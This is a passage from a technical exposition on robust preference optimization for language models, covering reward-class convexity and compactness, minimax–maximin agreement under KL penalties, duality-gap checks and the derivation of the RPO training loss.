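Compactness follows from the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, with the distance between two rewards defined as their largest difference on any input. By the theorem, a class of continuous functions on a compact space is compact if it is closed, one bound holds for all its members, and the members are equicontinuous. Equicontinuity means that for any ε > 0 there is a single distance between inputs within which no member changes by more than ε. Here that distance is ε/L, and the common bound is R_max. The class is closed because both inequalities still hold for the limit of any convergent sequence of rewards in the class.

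To prove the theorem, we take any sequence of rewards in the class and pick a subsequence whose values converge at every point of a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to every input. Because of the common bound on steepness, no reward in the class can change much over a short distance, so the values must converge at every other input too. The rewards in the earlier example, which jumped from 0 to 1 at ever greater response lengths, have no such common bound on a compact space.

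φ is continuous under this distance. If two rewards never differ by more than ε, the reward part of φ changes by at most 2ηε. Each reward difference in the loss also changes by at most 2ε, and the loss changes no faster than those differences. In total, φ changes by at most 2(η + 1)ε.

The class is therefore convex and compact, and Liu and colleagues give Lipschitz classes, along with linear ones, as examples of convex reward classes. For text with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, the set of inputs is finite and hence compact under any distance. However, the Lipschitz condition may then have no effect. If any two texts are at least 1 apart and L is at least R_max, every reward between 0 and R_max is L-Lipschitz. A smaller L rules out more rewards, but increases the risk of excluding the true one. Even a moderate L leaves a large class, which takes more data to learn from.

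### Neural networks

A reward network can be Lipschitz without the family it belongs to being convex. Let the input be a number x between −1 and 1, and consider all networks with one hidden unit of the form

r(x) = c · max(0, wx + b) + e.

The rewards max(0, x) and max(0, −x) belong to this family and are both 1-Lipschitz. Their average is |x|/2, which slopes down on one side of zero and up on the other. No network in the family can equal it, because each is flat on one side of its bend. The average is still 1-Lipschitz, which is enough to prove that the full class of 1-Lipschitz functions is convex, but not that this family is. Averaging the two networks' weights doesn't help, since it generally gives a different function from averaging their outputs.

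Larger networks have the same problem. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that the functions a fixed architecture can represent do not form a convex set, except possibly when the activation function is a polynomial. For many common activation functions, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within any fixed distance of it. The theorems cover standard feedforward networks, not transformers, but a developer has no more reason to expect convexity from transformers.

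A class of neural network rewards of fixed size may not be compact if its weights are unbounded. Petersen and colleagues find that, for most common activation functions, a sequence of networks can approach a function that no network of the same size represents. For example, the functions n · tanh(x + 1/n) − n · tanh(x) each need only two hidden units. As n grows, the weights grow without limit and the functions approach the derivative of tanh, which two tanh units cannot produce. An algorithm searching for the worst reward could follow such a sequence and never settle on a network.

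Bounding the weights prevents this. The allowed weights then form a compact set, and the network's output depends continuously on them, so the resulting functions also form a compact set. This argument works for transformers too. The bound has to be explicit, though. Zhu and colleagues warn that the rewards of neural networks trained in practice may not be bounded, and give this as a reason why it is hard to use networks with a method that subtracts a confidence width from each reward.

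A developer can thus make a network family compact by limiting its weights, but cannot make it convex that way. Maximin and minimax could still agree if the family is convex-like.

### What convex-likeness requires

For a single prompt, convex-likeness has a simple form. Since the probabilities of a policy add up to 1, we can move the baseline and the loss into the reward of each response. Define the adjusted reward

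s_r(a) = r(a) − E_base[r] + L_D(r)/η.

Then φ(π, r) is η times the average of s_r(a) over responses drawn from π, minus the KL penalty. The penalty is the same for every reward, so it cancels from the comparison. Convex-likeness says that for any r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight α, the class contains an r₃ with

s_r₃(a) ≤ α · s_r₁(a) + (1 − α) · s_r₂(a) for every response a.

The inequality has to hold for every response because the policy might always give that response. With several prompts, the requirement is slightly weaker. Each prompt has a largest excess, which is the most by which the baseline-adjusted reward of r₃ exceeds the average of the other two at any response. The mean of these largest excesses across prompts, multiplied by η, must be no larger than the amount by which r₃ lowers the loss.

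Without the data and the baseline, s_r is simply r. The class {(1, 0), (0, 1)} is not convex-like, because neither member is as low as their average, (0.5, 0.5), on both responses. Adding (0, 0) makes the class convex-like, since no average of the three rewards is below 0 on either response and (0, 0) can therefore always serve as r₃. The maximin and minimax values are then both 0.

Adding (0.4, 0.4) instead gives a class that is not convex-like but whose maximin and minimax values are still equal. The new reward is lower than (0.5, 0.5) on both responses, but the average of (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.2), and no member of the class is that low on both. The values are equal because an even mixture of the two responses scores at least 0.4 under all three rewards, and an opponent who moves first can choose (0.4, 0.4), under which every policy scores 0.4. Convex-likeness is sufficient for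 equal values but not necessary, so a developer should check further before rejecting a class that fails the test.

The baseline makes the test harder to pass. If it gives each response half the time, subtracting its expected reward turns both (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) into (0, 0), (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). The average of (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0) is (0.25, −0.25), and no reward in the class is at least as low on both responses. The class with (0, 0) passed without the baseline only because (0, 0) had a lower overall level, and the subtraction removes differences in level.

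Data can make the same class pass the test again. Suppose annotators compared the two responses many times and each response won half the comparisons. The loss is about 0.813 under (1, 0) or (0, 1) and 0.693 under (0, 0). With η = 0.1, the adjusted rewards are about (8.63, 7.63), (7.63, 8.63) and (6.93, 6.93). The third is lowest on both responses, so the class is convex-like. With η = 1, the adjusted rewards are about (1.31, 0.31), (0.31, 1.31) and (0.69, 0.69), and the class fails. Liu and colleagues note that the property depends on both φ and the class. A developer who changes η or collects more data has to repeat the test.

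Checking the baseline policy is a quick way to reject a candidate for r₃. The expected-reward terms in this policy's score cancel, leaving the loss minus a KL penalty that is the same for every reward. Convex-likeness therefore requires the loss of r₃ to be no higher than the weighted average of the losses of r₁ and r₂.

Suppose that r₁ and r₂ both have the lowest loss in the class. Then r₃ must have the same loss, and it must equal the average of r₁ and r₂, up to a constant for each prompt, on every response that the baseline can give. If it were lower than the average on one of these responses after baseline adjustment, it would have to be higher on another, because baseline-adjusted rewards average to zero under the baseline. Convex-likeness therefore gives r₃ the least room to differ from the average when r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well, and such rewards are the ones a robust method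 is supposed to hedge against.

A network family fails the test if it does not contain such an average. For example, if x is the response and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the one-unit family fails when max(0, x) and max(0, −x) fit the data equally well and no member fits better. A finite list of separately trained reward models has the same problem. It is compact, but it contains none of the averages between its members, so it usually needs one of the remedies for finite ensembles.

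### When one reward is worst for every policy

The maximin and minimax values agree, with no need to test for convexity or compactness, if one reward r_low gives every policy the lowest score it gets from any reward in the class. When the policy player moves first, r_low is the worst case for any policy it picks, so the maximin value is the best score achievable under r_low. An opponent who moves first can choose r_low and limit the policy player to that same score. The robust policy is therefore the best policy for r_low.

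A Lipschitz class is an example for data that reveal rewards directly. Let responses be positions from 0 to 4 on a line, with L = 0.1 and known rewards of 0.8 at position 0 and 0.6 at position 4. The reward at position 1 must be between 0.7 and 0.9 given the reward at position 0, and between 0.3 and 0.9 given the reward at position 4, which is three steps away. Together, these limits put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

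An optimist who assumes the highest possible reward everywhere picks position 1, where the reward could be 0.9. The lowest possible reward at position z is the larger of 0.8 − 0.1z and 0.2 + 0.1z, which is greatest at position 0. Maximin therefore picks position 0, which guarantees 0.8. The function of these lowest values is 0.1-Lipschitz and agrees with both known rewards, so it belongs to the class and serves as r_low.

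Comparisons would show only that position 0 is better than position 4 by 0.2, so the score must be relative to a baseline. Suppose the baseline chooses positions 0 and 1 with equal probability. The worst reward for always choosing position 0 makes position 1 better than position 0 by 0.1, while the worst reward for always choosing position 1 makes it worse by 0.1. No single reward does both. Without a KL penalty, the robust choice is now to mix the two positions evenly, which guarantees a score equal to the baseline's.

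The shortcut generally fails under a confidence set for the same reason. Baseline-adjusted rewards average to zero under the baseline, so lowering the reward of one response that the baseline gives means raising the reward of another. The shortcut still works in some special cases, such as when the baseline always gives position 0 in the example, because the lowest rewards relative to position 0 are still compatible with each other.

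Under φ, the shortcut works only when it offers little protection. A reward that is worst for every policy is also worst for the baseline policy. The baseline's score depends on the reward only through the loss, so this reward must have the lowest loss in the class. Ordinary training on a maximum-likelihood reward could then have produced the same robust policy, and the only caution is in the choice among rewards that fit equally well.

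This can happen unintentionally when η is small. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and one member's loss is at least 2ηR_max lower than every other's, that member is the worst case for every policy. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their experiments, so if R_max were 5, a gap of 0.05 in average loss would be enough. For a finite ensemble, the maximin and minimax values would then be equal, but the other members would not influence the policy.

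Several methods create a worst reward by letting the opponent change each response separately. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, start from a graph in which each response is a vertex and each edge carries the number of comparisons between two responses. The graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from these counts, measures an error v in the rewards by

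Σ N_ij · (v_i − v_j)²,

where N_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j and the sum covers each pair once. They normalise the rewards to sum to zero and prove that, if the graph is connected, this error is at most some ρ with high probability. The resulting set is an ellipsoid, which is convex and compact.

Ahmed and colleagues then replace the ellipsoid with a separate interval for each response, wide enough to contain all the values the ellipsoid allows. The same reward function is now the worst case for every policy. It gives each response its estimated reward minus κ(a), half the width of that response's interval. The robust policy is the ordinary policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(a)/β) and then renormalised, so a developer can adjust a trained model without training it again.

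The intervals ignore the dependence between the responses' rewards. With a thousand comparisons of A with B and one of A with C, κ is about 0.33√ρ for A and B and 0.67√ρ for C. In the ellipsoid, lowering C by 0.67√ρ requires raising A and B by about 0.33√ρ, so C can fall by √ρ relative to A. With the intervals, the opponent can lower all three at once, which lowers C by only 0.33√ρ relative to A. If the estimate puts C above A by 0.5√ρ, the policy built from the intervals still favours C, even though the ellipsoid allows C to be worse than A by 0.5√ρ.

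In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, Ahmed and colleagues' method averaged a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for the non-robust version, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model test is weaker evidence for the graph method because it used an ambiguity score computed from the model's own probabilities instead of the graph, and accuracy in predicting preferences stayed at 58%.

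*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar replacement in a proof. It uses a linear reward with an ellipsoidal confidence set, and equates the worst-case average reward with the average of the individual responses' worst-case rewards. For an ellipsoid, the average of the worst cases is generally only a lower bound on the worst-case average. Suppose two responses have features 1 and −1, and the single weight lies between −1 and 1. Each response has a worst-case reward of −1, so the average of the worst cases is −1, but an even mixture of the two has an average reward of 0 under every weight. The paper presents its penalty as theoretically equivalent to worst-case training, but this step shows only that the penalty is more pessimistic. This doesn't affect the paper's experimental evidence that the penalty reduces reward hacking.

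Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a response-by-response worst case from a softer opponent. They describe the uncertain reward of each response by a probability distribution p, for instance the scores from an ensemble of reward models. The opponent may replace p with another distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. Its best choice shifts probability towards low rewards in proportion to exp(−r/β). Substituting this choice gives the entropic-risk reward:

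r̃(x, a) = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

r̃ approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and its lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, but they say the two need not be equal.

If eight out of ten reward models score a response 1 and two score it 0, the mean is 0.8. The entropic-risk reward is about 0.70 for β = 1 and 0.16 for β = 0.1. The formula for normal distributions gives 0.71 for β = 1, but −0.09 for β = 0.1, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the formula as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

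Because the opponent treats each response separately, r̃ is worst for every policy and the order of play makes no difference. However, mixing responses no longer provides a hedge. For an ensemble of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with β = 1, both responses have an entropic-risk reward of 0.38, although an even mixture earns 0.5 under either model. As β approaches zero, both rewards approach 0, as if we had added (0, 0) to the class.

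Another problem is that each reward model's overall level is arbitrary. Lowering all of one model's scores by 10 doesn't change its fit, but the minimum rule then uses only that model's scores. A developer should therefore subtract each model's average baseline reward for each prompt before combining the scores.

### Rewards implied by a language model

Direct methods use the fact that each policy π is the best response, under a KL penalty, to the reward

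r_π(x, a) = β · log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)),

which is unique up to a constant for each prompt. That constant has no effect on φ. The reward class is then the set of rewards implied by the language models that training can reach.

If training could reach every policy that gives all responses positive probability, the class would contain every finite reward on a finite set of responses, up to these constants, and would be convex. An actual language model can reach only the policies that its architecture can represent. To see what convexity requires of them, average the rewards implied by π₁ and π₂:

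α · r_π₁ + (1 − α) · r_π₂ = β · log(π₁^α · π₂^(1−α) / π_ref).

The average is the reward implied by the geometric mixture

π₃(a|x) = π₁(a|x)^α · π₂(a|x)^(1−α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and contributes only a constant for each prompt. If π₁ gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and π₂ gives them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, their equal geometric mixture has probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Answering with each model half the time would give 0.7 and 0.3. Choosing between models at random is enough for the policy side of φ, but it does not produce the geometric mixture that the reward side needs.

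A transformer generates one token at a time, which makes the geometric mixture harder to represent. Suppose two models each start a response with H or T with equal probability. After H, both give two possible endings equal probability. After T, the first model gives the endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Mixing the models' next-token probabilities geometrically leaves the first token at 50% H. But the equal geometric mixture of their complete-response probabilities starts with H 62.5% of the time, because the models agree on the endings after H and disagree after T. A transformer representing this mixture would have to adjust its first-token probabilities to how much the two models agree on everything that could follow.

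Even training only the last layer doesn't make the implied reward class convex for responses longer than one token. Averaging the last-layer weights of two models mixes their next-token probabilities geometrically, so the class is convex for one-token responses. In longer responses, each token's normalising factor depends on the preceding text, so the factors do not combine into one constant per prompt.

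Compactness is a smaller concern. A response's implied reward falls without limit as its probability approaches zero, but bounded weights, a finite vocabulary and a length limit keep every probability above some positive number. With finitely many prompts, the set of all policies is usually compact, so the reward class does not have to be compact too.

Convex-likeness is therefore the unresolved condition for a trained transformer. Liu and colleagues assume that 𝓡 is convex-like, but their practical algorithm searches over the parameters of a language model. This replaces 𝓡 with the smaller class of rewards that the model can imply, and they do not show that this class is convex-like.

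## Checking that the policies agree, not only the values

Even when the maximin and minimax values agree, the policy that scores best under the minimax reward can have a much worse guarantee than the maximin policy.

In the two-response class with all the averaged rewards (w, 1 − w), and without the data or the KL penalty, the maximin and minimax values are both 0.5, and the minimax reward is (0.5, 0.5). Every policy scores 0.5 under this reward, so every policy is optimal for it, even the one that always gives the first response, whose worst-case reward is 0. Optimising the minimax reward therefore need not produce the even mixture, which is the only policy that guarantees 0.5.

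### How the KL penalty makes the policies equal

Let r̂ be a reward that solves the minimax problem, and let π_r̂ be the best policy for r̂. According to Theorem 5.6 of Liu and colleagues, π_r̂ solves the maximin problem when η and β are positive, the reward class is compact, and φ is convex-like in the reward.

The proof uses a duality gap that belongs to a particular policy and reward:

Gap(π, r) = max_π′ φ(π′, r) − min_r′ φ(π, r′).

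The first term is the highest score any policy can reach under r, and the second is the score that π guarantees. For the pair (π̂, r̂), these are the minimax and maximin values, which are equal by Fan's theorem, so the gap is zero.

Adding and subtracting φ(π̂, r̂) splits the gap into two parts:

[ max_π′ φ(π′, r̂) − φ(π̂, r̂) ] + [ φ(π̂, r̂) − min_r′ φ(π̂, r′) ].

Neither bracket can be negative, so both must be zero. Because the first is zero, π̂ is a best policy for r̂, and because the second is zero, r̂ is a worst reward for π̂. The pair (π̂, r̂) is therefore a saddle point.

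So far, the proof shows that the maximin policy is optimal for r̂, but not that every optimal policy for r̂ is a maximin policy, and in the example without a penalty most are not. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) proves a similar one-way result for learning from an expert's behaviour, showing that a saddle-point policy is optimal for the cost function paired with it. The converse need not hold, because that problem is a linear program, which can have many optimal solutions.

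The KL penalty closes this gap in the argument. The best policy π_r is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β) and divided by a normalising factor Z_r(x). Taking logarithms gives

β · log(π / π_r) = β · log(π / π_ref) − r + β · log Z_r.

Now average both sides over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. Rearranging and restoring the terms of φ that do not depend on the policy gives

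φ(π, r) = max_π′ φ(π′, r) − ηβ · E_x[ KL(π ‖ π_r) ].

The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, so π_r is the only best policy for r. Since π̂ is also a best policy for r̂, it must equal π_r̂, which completes the proof. This equality is guaranteed only for prompts that occur in the prompt distribution used in φ. On any other prompt, φ does not depend on the policy, so the theorem does not restrict what the model does.

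*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) has a corresponding result for games in which two language models compete for an annotator's preference. If one player switches from the equilibrium policy while the other keeps it, the player who switches loses exactly β times the divergence of the new policy from the equilibrium policy.

In the two-response example, a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy makes the even mixture the only best policy for the reward (0.5, 0.5). The reference policy need not be uniform for this result to hold. If it gives the first response 90% of the time and β = 0.1, the minimax reward becomes about (0.39, 0.61). The second response's higher reward exactly offsets the reference policy's bias toward the first, so the best policy is again the even mixture.

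Other penalties can supply the same uniqueness. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, replace the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

−Σ w(a) · π(a|x) · log π(a|x),

where each response has a positive weight w(a). Each term is strictly concave in the response's probability, so only one policy is best for a given reward. With this fact in place of the KL identity, they prove that the policies agree by the same steps as Liu and colleagues.

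### Unequal values remain unequal

Uniqueness helps only if the values agree. Suppose the class contains only the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference policy is uniform, η = 1 and there are no data. The even mixture has zero divergence from the reference policy and scores 0.5 under both rewards, so the maximin value is 0.5 for every β. If the opponent moves first, it must choose one of the two rewards, and the best policy then favours the response with reward 1.

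| β | Minimax value | Probability of the favoured response | Worst-case score of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | above 0.999 | −0.069 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.463 |

With β = 1, the minimax and maximin values differ by 0.120, but the minimax policy's guarantee is 0.342 below the maximin value. The difference between the two values therefore does not bound the shortfall in the policy's guarantee. A larger β reduces the shortfall in this example because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which is also the maximin policy. If the reference policy were poor, a large β would keep the policy close to a poor one.

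The KL penalty itself provides some robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward with such a penalty is equivalent to hedging against an opponent who may change the reward within a limited set. For one prompt, the opponent may subtract any amounts Δ(a) for which the average of exp(Δ(a)/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. Against the best policy for (1, 0) with β = 1, the opponent's most damaging choice is to subtract 0.380 from the first response's reward and add 0.620 to the second's. Both responses are then worth 0.620, so any policy earns 0.620.

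Changing the reward from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would require Δ = (1, −1). The average of exp(Δ) would then be about 1.54, so this change is outside the set. The set depends on β and the reference policy, not on the comparisons, so it need not contain the alternative reward that the data fail to rule out.

The example also suggests a check on training. When the maximin and minimax values agree, every minimax reward has π̂ as its best policy, so any two minimax rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt on the responses that the reference policy can produce. In the example, two minimax rewards have different best policies. If two training runs solve the minimax problem exactly but end with different policies on the training prompts, the two values cannot be equal. Real runs solve it only approximately, so a difference between their policies is harder to interpret.

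### Approximate solutions

Suppose the values agree and equal V, and training stops at a reward r whose best policy scores at most V + ε. The maximin policy scores at least V under every reward, including r. Substituting these two facts into the KL identity gives

V ≤ φ(π̂, r) ≤ V + ε − ηβ · E_x[ KL(π̂ ‖ π_r) ],

and therefore

E_x[ KL(π̂ ‖ π_r) ] ≤ ε / (ηβ).

Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem. If the minimax value exceeds the maximin value by g, and ε measures the distance from the minimax value, the same argument gives the bound (ε + g)/(ηβ). In the example with two rewards and β = 1, the bound is 0.120, which equals the divergence of the even mixture from the minimax policy.

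When ηβ is small, a small error in the minimax score can leave the policies far apart. The earlier class with all the averaged rewards shows this when η = 1, β = 0.01 and the reference policy is uniform. The best policy for (0.51, 0.49) scores about 0.504, only 0.004 above the minimax value. But this policy gives the first response 88% of the time, and its worst-case score is 0.116, compared with 0.5 for the even mixture. The divergence between the two policies is 0.434, which equals the bound.

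The bound is exact here because no comparisons count against the tilt from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49). With many comparisons, the same tilt would also raise the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving less of ε for a change in the policy. Small errors therefore matter most on responses with few comparisons, which are also where robust training is supposed to help.

A bound on divergence limits the loss in reward as well. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Pinsker's inequality implies that using π_r instead of π̂ lowers the average reward, under any reward in the class, by at most

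R_max · √( ε / (2ηβ) ).

In the last example this is 0.466, and the actual worst-case loss in average reward is 0.381.

For their statistical guarantee, Liu and colleagues let both η and β shrink like 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so their product shrinks like 1/N. If ε also shrinks like 1/N, the bound on the divergence between the policies stays constant. The bound goes to zero only if ε shrinks faster than 1/N. A developer who goes from 10,000 to a million comparisons would need to solve the minimax problem about a hundred times more accurately to keep the same bound.

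In ordinary training too, the error in the minimax objective must be very small to show that the policies agree. With η = 0.005, the value in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, and β = 0.01, ηβ is 0.00005. An error of 0.001 then allows a divergence of 20, which excludes very little. Keeping the divergence below 0.1 requires an error of at most 0.000005.

Rashidinejad and Tian recommend a weighted entropy, with each response weighted by the inverse of its length. If all responses have n tokens, this divides the divergence in the identity by n, and the bound becomes nε/(ηβ). For 1,000-token responses, the best policy is still unique, but at the same β an error of a given size can move it a thousand times as far in KL divergence as it could without the weighting.

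A penalty also changes the effect of errors in the estimated preferences. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) shows that in games between two language models with a strongly convex penalty, the duality gap is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Without strong convexity, the same argument gives only a linear bound. The constant in the quadratic bound grows as the penalty weakens, so very small penalties lose much of this benefit.

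### Estimating the duality gap of a trained pair

A developer usually does not know the minimax value, and so cannot calculate ε. The gap of the trained policy and reward is easier to estimate, and it is the sum of three amounts, none of them negative:

- how far the best score under r is above the minimax value
- how far the minimax value is above the maximin value
- how far the guarantee of π is below the maximin value

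If the gap is 0.01, the two values differ by at most 0.01, and the policy's guarantee is within 0.01 of the best possible. The developer can conclude this without first testing the class for convexity. The divergence of the maximin policy from π_r is also at most Gap(π, r)/(ηβ), whether or not the values agree.

A large gap is harder to interpret. In the first example of this section, the pair of (0.5, 0.5) and the policy that always gives the first response has a gap of 0.5, although the two values agree. That gap comes from the choice of policy, but in other cases a large gap may come from the reward class or incomplete training.

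In work on games between two policies, the corresponding gap is called exploitability and is the sum of the two players' shortfalls. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures each shortfall from the equilibrium value. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) measures it from the score of the trained pair, as Liu and colleagues do in their proof. Both give the same total, but the second is more practical because it does not require the equilibrium value, which is unknown.

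For a policy π and reward r, the policy player's shortfall is ηβ · E_x[KL(π ‖ π_r)]. With a direct method, the shortfall is zero because the trained model is by construction the best policy for the reward it implies. If the developer trained the reward model and policy separately, they can estimate the shortfall by training the policy further against the fixed reward, although this training may stop short of the best policy.

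The opponent's shortfall requires a search for the worst reward. The developer holds the policy fixed, draws responses from it and from the baseline policy, and trains a new reward model to minimise

η · (average reward of the policy's responses − average reward of the baseline's responses) + L_D(r′).

The KL term is constant during this search. Unlike maximin training, a final check needs this search for only one policy. The search should cover the class that the developer believes contains the true reward, since the guarantee applies only to that class. It also makes sense to include the trained reward r, if it belongs to the class, so that the estimated shortfall cannot be negative.

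A flexible reward model may learn to give low scores to the particular responses in the sample. The developer should therefore recalculate the two averages on fresh responses after the search. The loss still uses the original comparisons, because they are part of φ.

If the search misses the worst reward, the estimated guarantee for the policy is too high and the estimated gap is too small. For linear rewards, the search is a convex problem that standard methods can solve. For neural networks, a large estimated gap is good evidence of a problem, but a small one may only mean that the search failed. Running several searches from different starting points reduces this risk but does not remove it.

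Dividing the gap by η converts it to units of reward. With η = 0.005, a gap of 0.001 is 0.2 units. The gap can add at most this converted amount to Liu and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in true reward, because their proof uses the maximin policy's optimality only once, and a policy whose guarantee is lower by some amount adds that amount divided by η.

Sampling noise limits what a developer can establish this way. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, about 400 responses from the policy give its average reward with a standard error of 0.05. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.000005 would take about a million responses when η = 0.005. A developer can therefore check a policy's guarantee precisely enough to be useful, but can rarely prove that the policy is close to the maximin policy.

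In preference games between language models, the two players choose from the same set of policies and have mirrored objectives, so a copy of the trained policy can serve as the opponent. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses this symmetry to show that if the policy's guarantee is within ε of the best possible, the gap of the pair is at most 2ε. Reward learning lacks this shortcut because the opponent in φ chooses a reward, so a copy of the policy cannot take that role.

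### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, makes a trained policy deterministic and can therefore remove a maximin policy's guarantee.

Suppose the reward class contains (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and their averages, with no data or KL penalty. The maximin policy gives the first response 60% of the time, which guarantees a reward of 0.6. Always giving the more probable response lowers the guarantee to 0. Sampling at a lower temperature, which raises the probabilities to a power above 1 and renormalises them, lowers it less. At a temperature of 0.5, the first response's share rises to 69% and the guarantee falls to 0.46. At 0.2, the share is 88% and the guarantee is 0.17.

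The hedge from the KL penalty also weakens. In the earlier example with reward (1, 0) and β = 1, the stochastic policy earns at least 0.620 under every reward change in Brekelmans and colleagues' set. Always giving the first response guarantees only 0.307, because the opponent can focus on lowering that one reward.

Greedy decoding is not always harmful. In the example where C beat A in their only comparison, the maximin policy answered A about 95% of the time. Always answering A lowers the worst-case score by about 0.0007, or 0.07 in units of reward, and raises the true expected reward from 0.95 to 1. If a model varies only between paraphrases that have the same reward under every candidate, removing the variation does not change the reward. The loss is large when the most probable response is bad under some candidate reward and the less probable responses protect against that reward.

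For longer responses, greedy decoding may not even return the most probable one. If 60% of responses start with one token and split equally among three endings, each of those three responses has a probability of 20%. If the other 40% start with a different token and all end the same way, that response is twice as probable as any other, but greedy decoding never produces it.

Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding in one of their tests, on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. A variant of RPO solved 54.2% of the standard problems, the same as DPO, a direct method without the imitation loss. On the "Plus" version, the RPO variant solved 46.3% and DPO solved 43.9%. Greedy decoding tests the deterministic version of each model, whereas the theorem concerns the stochastic policy.

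A developer who wants the guarantee to apply to the deployed system should therefore repeat the search for the worst reward using responses generated with the deployed decoding settings. The developer can leave the KL term out of this search, because it does not depend on the reward and would mostly measure how improbable the chosen responses were under the reference policy.

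## Turning the minimax problem into a training loss

Because the best policy for a fixed reward has a closed form, the minimax problem reduces to a single minimisation over rewards. Liu and colleagues then rewrite each reward in terms of its best policy, which turns the minimisation into a loss for training a language model.

### Deriving RPO

For a fixed reward r, the best policy is, as before, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β):

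π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z_r(x), where Z_r(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β · log(π_r(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β · log Z_r(x).

The expected reward of π_r minus its KL penalty is therefore β · E_x[log Z_r(x)], and the minimax problem becomes

min_r η · ( β · E_x[log Z_r(x)] − E_base[r] ) + L_D(r).

Z_r(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. The baseline removes it. Averaging the formula for r over baseline responses gives

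E_base[r] = β · E_base[log π_r] − β · E_base[log π_ref] + β · E_x[log Z_r(x)].

When we subtract this from β · E_x[log Z_r(x)], the two normalising terms cancel and leave −β · E_base[log π_r] + β · E_base[log π_ref]. The π_ref term does not depend on r, so we can drop it. The normalising term also cancels in L_D, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

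Everything that remains depends on r only through π_r. Liu and colleagues therefore search directly over the parameters θ of a language model π_θ and minimise

L_RPO(θ) = ηβ · E_base[−log π_θ(a|x)] + L_D( β · log(π_θ / π_ref) ).

The first term is an imitation loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the baseline responses. It is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes as typically the first stage in adapting a pretrained model. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. With η = 0, RPO reduces to DPO.

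Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier methods had already added similar imitation terms to a preference loss. They contribute a justification for the term by showing that it is what remains of the opponent's minimization of the policy's reward. This justification holds only if the maximin and minimax problems agree for the rewards that the language model can imply, and those rewards generally do not form a convex class.

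The imitation term no longer contains the reference policy, so only the preference loss still ties the model to that policy. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives the ordinary SFT loss from a different min-max problem, in which a model imitates demonstrations, and finds that this loss also has no KL term. The paper links the missing term to the fact that SFT can move a model far from its starting point, and reports better instruction following with smaller learning rates.

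### How η changes the direction of an update

Consider one comparison, with preferred response a⁺ and rejected response a⁻, and use the preferred response as the baseline. Let w be the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the opposite choice:

w = σ( r̂(a⁻) − r̂(a⁺) ), where r̂(a) = β · log(π_θ(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)).

A gradient step on the RPO loss then moves the parameters in proportion to

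β · [ (w + η) · ∇log π_θ(a⁺|x) − w · ∇log π_θ(a⁻|x) ].

In DPO, η is zero and both gradients have the same coefficient. Changing β changes the step's length but not its direction. A positive η gives the preferred response's gradient a larger coefficient than the rejected one's, which turns the step towards raising the preferred response's probability.

Liu and colleagues say that β changes only the scale of the gradient. This is exactly true for a single comparison. Over a batch, β also affects how much each comparison counts, because w depends on β, so the total step can change direction. But the two coefficients within a comparison are equal for every value of β.

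At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so w is 0.5. With Liu and colleagues' value of η = 0.005, the coefficients are 0.505 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the other, and the step is almost the same as DPO's. Once the model has learned the comparison well enough for w to fall to 0.005, the preferred response's coefficient is twice the other's. The imitation term therefore matters most on comparisons that the model already ranks correctly.

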